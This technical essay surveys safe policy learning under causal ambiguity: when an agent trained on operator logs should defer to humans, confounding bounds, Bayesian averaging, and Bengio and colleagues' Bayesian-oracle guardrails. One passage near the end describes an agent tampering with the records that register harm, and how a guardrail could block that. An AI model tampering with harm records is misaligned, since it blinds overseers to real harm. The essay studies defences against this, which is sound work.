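
Adding the option to defer changes the results of the earlier rules. Under the worst-case rule, the agent defers, since deferring has an outage rate of 0.08, compared with 0.46. A veto at 0.1 rules out both of the agent's own actions but allows deferring. Deferring also has a largest regret of 0.06, compared with 0.25 for the best random mix. Its regret reaches 0.06 if restarting has an outage rate of 0.02, the lowest it might be.

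The operators' outage rate of 0.08 reflects how they worked when the logs were recorded. It stops applying if they lose access to the signal, get out of practice or start to follow the agent's suggestions. It is also an average over all cases. If the agent keeps the easy decisions and hands back the hard ones, the operators will probably have outages in more than 8 per cent of the cases they receive. The owners therefore need the logged rate for the kind of case the agent hands back.

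### What logs alone cannot justify

With observational data and no further assumptions, no policy is guaranteed to cause less harm than the baseline. The proof needs only one model:

1. Take the model in which, in every logged case, any action other than the one people took would have led to harm. It reproduces the data exactly, so it belongs to the compatible set.
2. In this model, an agent that does what people did in a given case gets the same outcome, and an agent that does anything else causes harm. It never improves on them.
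3. The agent's rate of harm in this model is therefore at least the baseline's, and so is its highest possible harm.

The natural bounds give the same result as a formula. Suppose a policy takes action x with probability π(x | c) when the recorded circumstances are c. The share of cases that it is guaranteed to get through without harm is

Σ π(x | c) × P(x, no harm, c),

where the sum runs over all actions and circumstances. No π(x | c) can exceed 1, so the sum cannot exceed P(no harm), which is the baseline's own success rate. For the server, an agent that restarts with probability a has a guarantee of 0.38a + 0.54(1 − a), which is at most 0.54. The operators achieve 0.92. An agent can tie with the baseline only if, in each set of circumstances, a single action accounts for all the recorded successes and the agent always takes it.

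The proof holds even if the operators are bad at their job. If 90 per cent of their decisions had ended in an outage, the logs would still fit a model in which every alternative was worse. An overseer who demanded a guarantee from logs alone would therefore never replace any operators, even incompetent ones.

However, if the engineer is right that a restart never causes an extra outage, always restarting has an outage rate of at most 0.08, so the agent can take over without making things worse. A weaker assumption would also be enough, namely that a restart would have failed at most 10 per cent of the time in the cases where the operators held back, because 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10 is also 0.08. The earlier limit of 20 per cent is too loose, since it allows an outage rate of up to 0.14.

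### Adding experiments to the logs

A trial can also exceed the outage limit. Suppose the owners toss a coin to decide each restart. If the hidden-signal model is true, they will find outage rates of 0.50 and 0.10, both above the limit of 0.08, so an agent without the signal should leave the decision to the operators. If the no-signal model is true, restarts have an outage rate of 0.05, and the agent can take over.

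The agent can also combine the trial with the logs to work out when to overrule the operators. In the logs, 2 per cent of all cases are restarts followed by an outage. If the trial's outage rate is 50 per cent, the other 48 percentage points must come from the 60 per cent of cases in which operators would have held back. Restarting against their judgement would then cause an outage 0.48/0.60 = 80 per cent of the time. If the trial's outage rate is 5 per cent, the same calculation gives 0.03/0.60 = 5 per cent. Leaving the server alone in those cases leads to an outage 10 per cent of the time, so the agent should restart whenever the operators would hold back.

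Real trials often record less than the agent will know when it acts. Joshi, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Towards Safe Policy Learning under Partial Identifiability*, consider logs that include two sets of characteristics, C1 and C2, a trial that recorded only C1 and another that recorded only C2. The agent wants a policy that uses both. With Y = 1 for a good outcome, they choose the policy π that maximises

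min over compatible models M of E_π(Y; M) − E(Y),

where E_π(Y; M) is the success rate of π in model M and E(Y) is the baseline's success rate. Since E(Y) is the same in every compatible model, subtracting it does not affect which policy comes out best. This is the worst-case rule with a pass mark added. Joshi and colleagues describe their algorithm as guaranteed to match the baseline, but this holds only when the maximum is zero or more. If it is negative, as it always is for the server's logs alone, the owners should keep the operators.

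To compute the minimum, they need a lower bound on the share of all cases that belong to a group (c1, c2) and would do well under action x. They derive four, writing y for a good outcome:

- logs only: P(x, y, c1, c2), the natural bound
- logs and the C1 trial: P(y, c1 | do(x)) − P(x, y, c1, not c2) − P(not x, c1, not c2)
- logs and the C2 trial: the same expression with c1 and c2 exchanged
- logs and both trials: P(y, c1 | do(x)) − P(y, not c2 | do(x)) + P(x, y, not c1, not c2)

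The largest of the four lower bounds is valid and provably sharp for any one group. Adding these bounds over all groups gives a valid guarantee for a policy, but the guarantee may be lower than necessary because the worst cases for different groups need not occur in the same model.

The numerical example has two yes-or-no characteristics, C1 and C2. In 81 per cent of cases, C1 = 0 and C2 = 1. Action 0 always succeeds for this group, so the true value of the bounded quantity is 0.81. The decision-makers chose action 0 for half of the group.

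1. From the logs alone, only the half who received action 0 count as successes, which gives 0.405.
2. The C1 trial shows that 81 per cent of all cases have C1 = 0 and do well under action 0, but not how many of these have C2 = 1. According to the logs, 9 per cent of cases have C1 = 0 and C2 = 0, and the half of them who received action 0 all did badly. At most the other 4.5 per cent can be among the successes, so the bound rises to 0.81 − 0.045 = 0.765.
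3. The C2 trial shows that only 1 per cent of all cases have C2 = 0 and do well under action 0. The logs place half of these in the group with C1 = 1, which leaves at most 0.5 per cent with C1 = 0. The bound rises to 0.805.

The baseline in this example succeeds half the time. With the logs alone, the best policy is guaranteed exactly 0.50 over all four groups, which ties the baseline. With the trials, one group by itself contributes 0.765 or 0.805, so the agent can replace the decision-makers and be certain of doing better. Neither trial recorded both of the characteristics the agent uses.

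Joshi and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 1,000 cases from each of the three sources. They scored each case with a small neural network and treated those above a threshold. Policies that used bounds from the trials had better average outcomes than both the baseline and a policy that used only the natural bound. The bound that needs both trials gave no further improvement in this simulation.

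Joshi and colleagues then used data from the International Stroke Trial, a large randomised study that included aspirin, with survival at six months as the outcome. They drew a biased sample in which treatment depended on age, sex, blood pressure and whether the patient was conscious, and then hid that last variable. The learned policies did better than the baseline on held-out patients, but the policies that used trial bounds did not differ significantly from the one that used only the natural bound. The natural bound can never certify an improvement, so its success here reflects this dataset and not the guarantee. Joshi and colleagues also describe the baseline as depending on age, sex and blood pressure but not on the hidden variable, so it may be closer to an imitation of the biased decisions than to the decisions themselves, and easier to beat.

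The guarantee also doesn't account for sampling error. The algorithm treats its estimated bounds as exact and uses the largest of the four for each group. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so with limited data the agent is likely to overstate what it can guarantee.

### A baseline that software can copy

The server's owners depend on their operators because nobody recorded the signal. When the baseline is a written formula, software can reproduce it exactly. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies such a formula, the Public Safety Assessment, which judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, consult when deciding on what terms to release people awaiting trial. One part of the assessment flags people at elevated risk of a new violent offence. It gives two points for a current violent offence (three if the person is 20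 or younger), adds points for a pending charge and for earlier convictions, and flags the person once the total reaches four.

Everybody with four points gets the flag and nobody with three does, so the ambiguity comes from actions nobody tried, not from hidden confounding. An earlier field experiment randomized whether the judge saw the assessment across 1,891 cases, but it never varied the scores, so it doesn't show what would happen under a different formula.

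For any new formula, the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues takes outcomes from the records wherever the new and old formulas agree. Where they disagree, it uses an assumption, such as a limit on how quickly risk can change between similar people, to compute a range. It then selects the formula with the best worst case. The result is never worse than the existing formula, for a simple reason:

1. The existing formula is one of the candidates, and its value is the same in every compatible model.
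2. The selected formula has the best worst case, so its worst case is at least as good as the existing formula's value.
3. Its true value is at least as good as its worst case, provided that the assumption behind the ranges is true.

In one illustration, the existing rule treats everyone at level 10 or above on a scale, although treatment would help at every level. The safe rule assumes that average outcomes under the same action change by at most about 0.9 percentage points from one level to the next, so the effect of treatment is less certain further below level 10. It extends treatment only down to level 4, because treatment at lower levels might do harm. This raises welfare by 2.5 per cent, while treating everyone would raise it by 4.2 per cent. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that the welfare gap between the safe rule and the best rule is never more than the width of the remaining ambiguity.

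In another illustration, the existing rule treats only people who have both of two characteristics. If the effects of the characteristics are additive, the outcomes of untreated people are enough to infer what would happen to the treated people without treatment. The safe rule can therefore withdraw treatment, but it can't extend treatment to others because everyone treated in the records has both characteristics.

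For the real assessment, the method safely classified more people as lower risk when a new violent offence was given a low enough weight, and kept the existing score when the weight was high. Removing a flag has a known benefit but might increase violent crime by an amount known only within a range, so the more weight a violent offence has, the more the top of that range counts against any change. The method also kept the existing recommendations on cash bail, because the data were too noisy to establish an improvement with reasonable confidence.

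The existing score may not be a good one. If it flags some people unnecessarily, the method will keep flagging them until someone can prove that a change is safe. "No worse than before" also depends on how much weight the designers gave each outcome, and the people being flagged may weigh the outcomes differently.

### Limiting the strength of the confounding

Without a trial or a written formula, analysts usually assume a limit on how strongly hidden causes influenced decisions. In the marginal sensitivity model, this limit is a number Γ of at least 1. Among cases that look the same in the records, the odds of the action under any state of the hidden causes are assumed to differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor of Γ, so Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. The operators restarted in 40 per cent of cases. With Γ = 2, they would have restarted in between 25 and 57 per cent of cases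 in any state of the hidden signal.

For the server, the worst case is easy to work out. There were 40 restarts for every 60 occasions on which the operators held back, so on average each logged restart has to stand in for 1.5 unobserved ones. In the worst case, a restart that ended in an outage stands in for 1.5 × Γ. Such restarts make up 2 per cent of all cases, so the highest possible outage rate for always restarting is

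0.02 + 1.5 × Γ × 0.02 = 0.02 + 0.03Γ,

for any Γ up to 19. This equals the operators' 0.08 at Γ = 2. An overseer who can defend a limit of 2 can let the agent restart every time, and one who can defend only a limit of 4 faces a possible rate of 0.14 and should keep the operators. No finite Γ covers the hidden-signal model, in which the operators always restarted in one state and never in the other. Setting Γ = 10 may look very cautious, but it caps the outage rate at 0.32 when the rate in that model is 0.50.

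Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou used this model in 2018 to learn policies with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. Their algorithm searches for the most damaging hidden confounding while it adjusts the policy. In *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), Hess, Frauen and colleagues point out that this search is unstable because it divides each outcome by the probability of the action taken, which gives rare actions very large weights. They replace the search with a formula for the worst case that gives the worst outcomes the heaviest weight Γ allows, as in the server example. They then correct for errors in the formula's estimated inputs, which gives their estimator the lowest variance possible for an unbiased estimator.

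Their simulation set Γ to the true strength of the confounding and measured how much each method improved average outcomes compared with assigning treatment at random.

| True strength of confounding (Γ) | Standard method, ignoring confounding | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

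In practice nobody knows the true strength of hidden confounding, Γ. When Hess and colleagues fixed it at 7 and tried settings from 1 to 100, their method did better than the standard one even at 100. The older method soon returned to the baseline when the setting was too high. They present this as a weakness, which it was in their experiment because the baseline was random assignment. When the baseline is skilled operators, returning to them is the right response to a very large Γ, because no alternative is then certain to do better.

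They also give a test for replacing a baseline. The new policy passes if its highest possible harm is below the old policy's lowest possible harm by more than a margin for sampling error. This is stricter than necessary when the old policy produced the records, because its harm is then known and needs no range.

They also tested the method on real patients, using the stroke trial again but with four options: aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They removed 60 per cent of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60 per cent of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted the blood-pressure column. With Γ set to 24, their method found the best policy of those compared, but it did poorly when Γ was very small. They could tell because they could check the policies against the original trial. An overseer with only the confounded records would have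 to choose Γ by judgement.

### What caution costs when nothing is hidden

At a confounding strength of 2, the sharper method gained about 14 per cent less than the standard method that ignored confounding. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2025) examines this shortfall at confounding strengths down to zero. Its simulated patients have five recorded characteristics and three possible treatments, and an instrument with three levels influences which treatment they receive. The cautious rule calculates a range of possible success rates for each treatment. It then subtracts each treatment's lowest possible rate from the highest possible rate among the alternatives, and picks the treatment with the smallest difference. This is a form of minimax regret without randomising.

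An ordinary neural network that predicted outcomes from the records did better than the cautious rule when there was no hidden confounding. More data did not close the gap, because as the sample grew to 20,000 patients, the cautious learners approached only the best cautious policy. That policy is worse than the best policy overall because it still allows for a confounder that doesn't exist.

When Hruza and colleagues made the confounding stronger, the cautious learners overtook the standard methods once the strength passed 2 on the simulation's own scale. Without confounding, the standard methods chose the best treatment for about 78 to 93 per cent of patients. At a strength of 10, the highest tested, this fell to about 57 per cent for one method and 70 per cent for the others. The comparison slightly favours the cautious learners, because the researchers computed those learners' ranges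 from the true probabilities instead of estimating them.

Cautious learners lose the most when the ranges are wide. They did no better than an uninformed choice when the instrument had no influence on treatment, and they matched the best policy when its influence was strong. They also did much worse when there were more treatments than levels of the instrument. These learners have no baseline to return to, so they must choose a treatment however wide the ranges are. A system that could hand such cases to a competent doctor would avoid much of this loss.

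### Agents that simulate, discard and defer

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tests agents that can hand a decision back. For each candidate action, the agent simulates the next three steps with a learned model of its environment. It discards every action that leads to an unsafe state in the simulation. It then takes the remaining action that best serves its goal, or defers if none remain.

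The environments were seven artificial causal systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each system had 300 episodes. In each episode the agent had six candidate actions, and in a quarter of episodes none was safe. The safety variable was always downstream of other variables, so the agent had to predict indirect effects. Madapathi compared four models. One learns a graph of which variables influence which and a separate mechanism for each observed variable, and the other three have no such structure. The score for safety violations is 0 for an agent that simulates with the true mechanisms and 1 for an agent that predicts no change.

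| Test | Model with causal structure | Best model without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, actions that set one variable | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, actions that set two variables | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, actions that set one variable | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The difference in the top row is within the noise. The structured model has a clearer advantage on actions that set two variables, which never occurred in training, because it can combine mechanisms it learned separately. It didn't get its results by deferring more often. On the 10-variable systems, it reached its goal in 73 per cent of episodes, and no safe agent could have exceeded 75 per cent.

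Structure helped only when it applied to the right variables. When the same kind of model had to learn its own internal variables, it scored 0.68 and 0.90, worse than every unstructured model, because an action on an internal variable didn't correspond to the real action. Much of the unstructured models' disadvantage disappeared when the planner overwrote the affected variable with its new value before continuing the simulation.

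Madapathi withdraws an earlier version's claim of 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer, a widely used type of neural network. Re-examination showed that the causal model had learned an empty graph in every run, with no variable influencing any other. The earlier version had treated a difference of eight arrows between the learned graph and the true one as accurate learning, but the true graph had only eight arrows, and the model had missed them all. The test was also too easy, because every action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so no agent had to foresee an indirect effect. In addition, the unsafe values lay outside the range in the training data. When they were moved inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6 to 2.0 per cent.

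Even in the corrected study, every agent performed well short of the ideal, and giving the model the true graph barely helped on the smaller systems. The remaining errors came from noisy observations and imperfectly learned mechanisms. The conditions were also favourable, because the training data came from random interventions and had no hidden confounders.

The agents use a single model and trust its predictions, so they defer when that model predicts harm but not when the data leave the harm uncertain. Such an agent, trained on the server logs, would restart. To defer, it would have to apply the veto rule to the whole compatible set, which at a threshold of 0.1 leaves the decision to the operators.

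## Weighing the models by how plausible they are

The veto, worst-case and minimax-regret rules treat all compatible models alike, so a far-fetched model can block an action as easily as one that every engineer finds plausible. An agent can avoid this by assigning each model a probability and giving improbable models less weight. But the logs cannot determine the relative probabilities of models that fit them equally well. Somebody has to choose these probabilities beforehand, and more data of the same kind will not correct a bad choice.

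### Averaging over causal models

Bayesian averaging starts with a prior, which gives every causal model a probability before the data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the model's likelihood (the probability of the observed data under that model) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities. The averaged probability of harm is

P(h | do(x), data) = Σ P(M | data) × P_M(h | do(x)),

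where the sum runs over the causal models M.

Suppose the server's agent considers only the no-signal and hidden-signal models, and gives the hidden-signal model probability w. The averaged outage probability for a restart is 0.05(1 − w) + 0.50w, or 0.05 + 0.45w. Leaving the server alone has an outage probability of 0.10 in both models. The agent therefore restarts if w is below 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

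The main argument for averaging comes from decision theory. Savage's theorem shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, acts as if they had a probability for every uncertain event and chose the action with the highest expected utility. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) extends this to unknown causal models by adding the axiom that choosing an action means intervening in the true model. With finitely many actions and outcomes, the decision-maker then acts as if they had a probability distribution over causal models and averaged each action's expected utility over that distribution.

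The theorem does not restrict that distribution. An owner who sets w at 5 per cent restarts the server and one who sets it at 50 per cent does not, and both satisfy the axioms.

A flat prior has the same problem. If the agent treats every outage rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the combinations that nobody tried, its averages are the midpoints of the natural bounds, 0.32 for restarting and 0.26 for leaving the server alone. The agent is then making a strong assumption, which the logs don't support, that half of the untried cases would have an outage, when only 8 per cent of logged cases had one.

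### Why the data never change the weights

For any two models, the posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods. Every possible log has the same probability under both server models, so this ratio is always 1. If w is 5 per cent before the agent reads the logs, it is still 5 per cent after a million entries.

When the competing models are causal graphs with unknown parameters, the posterior can move at first, but it does not reach certainty. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) studies linear models with Gaussian noise in which one variable causes another. As the sample grows, the posterior probability of the true direction approaches a limit below 1, which depends on how much prior density each graph assigns to the true data distribution. If the densities are equal, the posterior stays evenly split.

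For the server logs, the ratio of about 3.3 to 1 in favor of "outages influence restarts" is the ratio of the densities that flat priors on each graph give to the logged distribution, so a longer log would not change it.

Other work finds the same limit under different assumptions. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) gives priors under which equivalent graphs always get the same posterior probability, so the predicted result of an intervention is a mixture of two separate curves. *Consistent DAG Selection for Bayesian Causal Discovery under Model Misspecification* (2025) considers analysts who assume the wrong kind of noise. Their posterior can still identify the right equivalence class, but not the right graph within it.

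### An average that may match no model

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) prove in *FADO* how the average behaves as data accumulate. They trained a neural network on artificial data tables, each generated by a causal model with known effects. Given a new table, the network estimates how much changing each of the other variables would change the outcome. Because training penalises squared error, the ideal network returns the posterior mean, the average effect over all causal models weighted by their posterior probabilities.

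If all the models that fit the data agree about the effects, the posterior mean approaches the true effect as the table grows. If they disagree, it approaches the prior-weighted average of their effects. The proof assumes that effects are bounded and that the prior does not change abruptly between similar data distributions. It also shows that no method using only observational data can have a squared error, averaged over the models that fit, smaller than the prior-weighted variance of their effects.

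In their example, two variables have a correlation of 0.6. In one model X causes Y, and moving X from one standard deviation below its mean to one above raises Y by 1.2 standard deviations. In the other, Y causes X, so moving X does not change Y. With equal priors, the posterior mean of the effect on Y is 0.6 standard deviations, which is wrong in both models.

| Estimate of the effect | Squared error if X causes Y | Squared error if Y causes X |
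|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean (0.6) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Take the association at face value (1.2) | 0.00 | 1.44 |
| Assume no effect (0) | 1.44 | 0.00 |

Every estimate has a worst-case error of at least 0.36. Flaxman and colleagues list three alternatives: making identifying assumptions, using data from interventions, or declining to answer. On new artificial data from linear models, their trained network's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects. This fell to 0.74 for the family with hidden confounders, compared with 0.60 for simple correlations.

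An agent that gives the two server models equal weight puts the outage probability for a restart at 0.275. This estimate is off by 0.225 whichever model is correct, which equals the observational floor for the pair.

A single number also doesn't show how much the models' estimates differ. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) splits the uncertainty about an effect into the average uncertainty within each graph and the variation in the mean effect between graphs. An analyst who picks one graph and reports only the uncertainty within it can seem far too certain. For the server with w at 10 per cent, the standard deviation between the two models is 0.135, around an average of 0.095. By comparison, the sampling error on the logged restarts, with 1,000 decisions, is about 0.01.

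This matters most when an agent repeats an action many times. With w at 10 per cent, the average predicts 95 outages from 1,000 restarts, slightly fewer than the 100 expected if the agent leaves the servers alone. But the no-signal model predicts about 50 outages and the hidden-signal model about 500, so the agent is accepting a one-in-ten chance of about 500 outages. Because the same model is true of all the servers, restarting more of them will not bring the outage rate closer to the average prediction.

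### The most harmful theory that is still plausible

A safety rule can take plausibility into account without averaging. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the data, one of whom is right. In a vote, the majority may overrule the member who correctly foresees a disaster. The committee would be safe if it always adopted its most pessimistic member's estimate, but some members are wiser than others, so the researchers look for a pessimistic theory that also has a reasonably high posterior probability. A guardrail, which checks each action before the agent takes it, rejects the action if the probability of harm under that theory exceeds a threshold.

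A theory here is a probability distribution over observations, together with a harm probability for each action in each situation. The first result concerns independent observations from one fixed distribution (i.i.d. data). The guardrail uses the theory with the largest product

(posterior probability) × (probability of harm).

The theorem states that, after enough observations, the true harm probability is never above the harm probability under this theory. The proof has three steps:

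1. With enough data, the true theory has a higher posterior than any other.
2. The chosen theory has the largest product, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's.
3. The chosen theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's. Its harm probability must then be at least as high, or its product would be smaller.

The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. According to the paper, how quickly the true theory gains on a rival depends on the relative entropy between them, a measure of how differently they predict the data. Each observation raises the logarithm of the true theory's odds against the rival by this amount on average. Suppose the true outage rate is 10 per cent, a rival theory puts it at 5 per cent, and the rival starts with a prior 1,000 times higher. The true theory then needs about 330 observations, on average, to become as probable as the rival.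 If the two theories predict the same observations, the relative entropy is zero and the true theory never catches up.

### Failure when theories are indistinguishable

Bengio and colleagues state explicitly that Step 1 requires all the theories to be distinct as distributions over observations. Causal models in a compatible set violate this condition because, by definition, they all generate the same data.

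Suppose two theories predict exactly the same observations but disagree about a proposed action. The benign theory has a prior of 0.999 and puts the probability of harm at 0.001. The dangerous theory has a prior of 0.001 and puts it at 0.6. The products are

- benign: 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999
- dangerous: 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006

The rule selects the benign theory and gives a harm probability of 0.001. If the dangerous theory is true, this figure is 600 times too low, and no amount of data will correct it because the posteriors always equal the priors. A slightly different prior would reverse the choice, since the rule selects the dangerous theory once that theory's prior exceeds about 0.0017.

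The same thing can happen with the server. If the hidden-signal model has a prior of 5 per cent, its product for a restart is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, and the no-signal model's is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The rule therefore uses the no-signal model's outage probability of 0.05, which is below the veto threshold of 0.1, so the veto does not block the restart.

### A bound that keeps dangerous theories in view

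The paper's second result no longer requires the theories to be distinct, and it allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, as happens when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The proof shows that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall very far, and it does not rely on that theory coming to dominate the others.

Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory, so that a high W means the true theory looks implausible.

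1. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/p(z). Here p(z) is the probability of z under the true theory, and m(z) is its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their current posteriors.
2. Observations really occur with probability p(z), so the expected value of this factor is Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z). The p(z) terms cancel and leave a sum of m(z), which is at most 1. On average, then, W does not rise. A process with this property is a supermartingale.
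3. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value.
4. Set k = 1/δ, where δ is the chance of failure that the overseer will accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

The paper compares W to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had a better than 1 in 20 chance of rising twentyfold, an investor could make money on average by buying at the start and selling if it did.

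The guardrail then needs a credible set, which contains the theories with high enough posteriors. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Since that combined posterior is never more than 1, any theory with a posterior of at least α is in the set. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true theory at every moment. Whenever the set contains the true theory, the true harm probability of any action the agent might consider is at most the highest harm probability for that action under the theories in the set.

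An overseer can use this guarantee without knowing which theory is true. For a given α and δ, it holds if the true theory's prior is above α/δ. With α = 0.00004 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0008, and the dangerous theory in the example has a prior above that.

| Rule | Harm probability it reports |
|---|---|
| Largest posterior × harm | 0.001 |
| Bayesian average | 0.0016 |
| Credible set, α = 0.01 | 0.001 |
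| Credible set, α = 0.00004 | 0.6 |
| Every theory, unweighted | 0.6 |

In this example the set keeps the dangerous theory as long as α is no higher than 0.001, because the theory's posterior cannot change. The theorem requires a smaller α because in other cases the data can be misleading. In one such case from the paper, the first observation is certain under a rival theory but has only probability δ under the true one, and both theories then predict fair coin tosses. If that observation occurs, the posterior of the true theory drops to roughly δ times its prior and stays there. With a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it would stay at about 0.00005, and a set with α = 0.001 would permanently exclude the true theory.

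The paper also gives a weaker bound that needs no credible set. This bound is the largest product of posterior and harm, divided by δ times the prior of the true theory. If the dangerous theory is true, the bound is 0.000999/0.00005, or about 20, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

A value of α that is too large can also discard theories arbitrarily. Suppose the agent considers 100 equally plausible outage rates for restarts against the operators' signal, spaced evenly between 0 and 1. With α = 0.05, the set keeps only the first 20, because the twenty-first accounts for less than 5 per cent of the running total of plausibility. Since all 100 are tied, their order is set by convention. If the list starts with the lowest rates, the highest outage probability in the set is about 0.14, whereas the full list goes up to 0.62. With δ = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be below 0.0005,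 which keeps all 100. Designers who divide a hypothesis into finer versions therefore need to lower α to match.

The drawback of a small α is caution. If the benign theory is true, the credible set still blocks a nearly harmless action at any threshold below 0.6, and more data will not change this. A smaller α also allows a larger set. When the most probable theory has a posterior of one half, the set can contain at most 69 theories with α = 0.01, but about 17,000 with α = 0.00004.

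Bengio and colleagues describe a pair of indistinguishable theories particularly relevant to AI. In the first, H = 1 means that harm has occurred, and in the second, it means that someone or something has recorded harm. While the recording system works, the theories make identical predictions, so their odds stay at the prior odds. If an agent tampers with the records, the data start to follow the second theory, and the first, the one people care about, becomes less probable. But with a small enough α, the credible set very probably contains both theories while the records are accurate. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper.

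### The exploding bandit

An experiment tested these ideas on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms (a "bandit"). Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each payout includes random noise. Each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. The agent favours arms it expects to pay well and updates its beliefs after every pull.

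If a payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The level is the typical average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, at several thresholds for the acceptable risk per step:

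- the largest product of posterior and harm
- the highest harm in the credible set, for various values of α
- the Bayesian average
- a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true theory

The cheating guardrail nearly eliminated explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at a threshold of 0.1. Its estimates were perfect, so the explosions happened because the threshold was too high. If every step carries a risk of 0.1, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 0.93. To keep the risk per episode to 5 per cent, the threshold per step would have to be about 0.002.

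The credible-set guardrail's behaviour depended strongly on α. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1, explosions ended so many episodes early that reward began to fall. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The Bayesian average prevented all explosions at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones.

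The product rule was about as cautious as the credible set with a low α, even though the experiment violates the rule's assumptions. The flat prior partly explains this: all 1,024 theories start with equal weight, so the largest product initially belongs to whichever theory predicts the most harm. With priors of 0.999 and 0.001, the same rule tends to be incautious.

In a separate run without guardrails, the researchers checked how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. This happened more often than the theorem guarantees, but the average is misleading because the successes came mainly from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. Because each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about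 0.001.

The experiment shows how the guardrails perform when data are scarce, but it does not test the case where no amount of data can settle which theory is correct. Two lists can be indistinguishable if they imply the same average reward for every arm, but they then also imply the same danger, because an explosion depends only on the reward. A test of causal ambiguity would need theories that make the same predictions about every reward an agent could observe but different predictions about explosions.

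### Is the true theory among those considered?

Both bounds assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is one of those the system considers and has a positive prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the bounds, objects that nobody can check this independently. To verify it for a system that acts in the open world, an overseer would have to show that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is at stake, which is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve. If the assumption fails, the critique argues, the theorem provides no guarantee, not even an approximate version of the bound.

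Bengio and colleagues offer a partial reply for i.i.d. data. When the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in relative entropy, so these can take its place in the first theorem. But the posterior may never settle on one of them. In their example, a coin is fair but the only theories are that it lands heads 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

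The reply does not restore the bound on harm, because a theory that predicts the data well can still be badly wrong about the effect of an action. Suppose the agent considers only models without hidden causes and the hidden-signal model is true. The no-signal model then matches the true distribution of the data exactly, with a relative entropy of zero, but it puts the outage probability of a restart at 0.05 instead of 0.50.

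The researchers also hope for bounds that rest on partial explanations, such as people's cautious accounts of what might go wrong. These bounds might hold even if no single theory is right about everything, but nobody has derived them yet.

The circularity objection is strongest for open-ended systems. In a small, well-defined problem, an overseer can sometimes establish realizability without knowing the risk in advance. In the server case, a system that considers all possible proportions of the four response types includes the true model, whatever the operators' signal was.

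The critique's second objection applies to this solution. The proofs need a countable set of theories, meaning one that can be written as a list. The possible proportions form a continuum, and a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero, so δ times the prior of the truth is also zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to known results for continuous parameters, which show that the posterior narrows around the true value at a predictable rate under certain conditions. One condition is that the data contain information about the parameter, but the logs contain none about restarts against the signal.

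For the server, a fine grid is a better answer. Neighbouring values on a grid with steps of 0.01 change the outage probability of a restart by only 0.006, so a grid point close to the true value is good enough. The theorem does not strictly apply when the true value lies between grid points, but all the points along this grid fit the logs equally well, so the nearest one cannot be ruled out using the logs.

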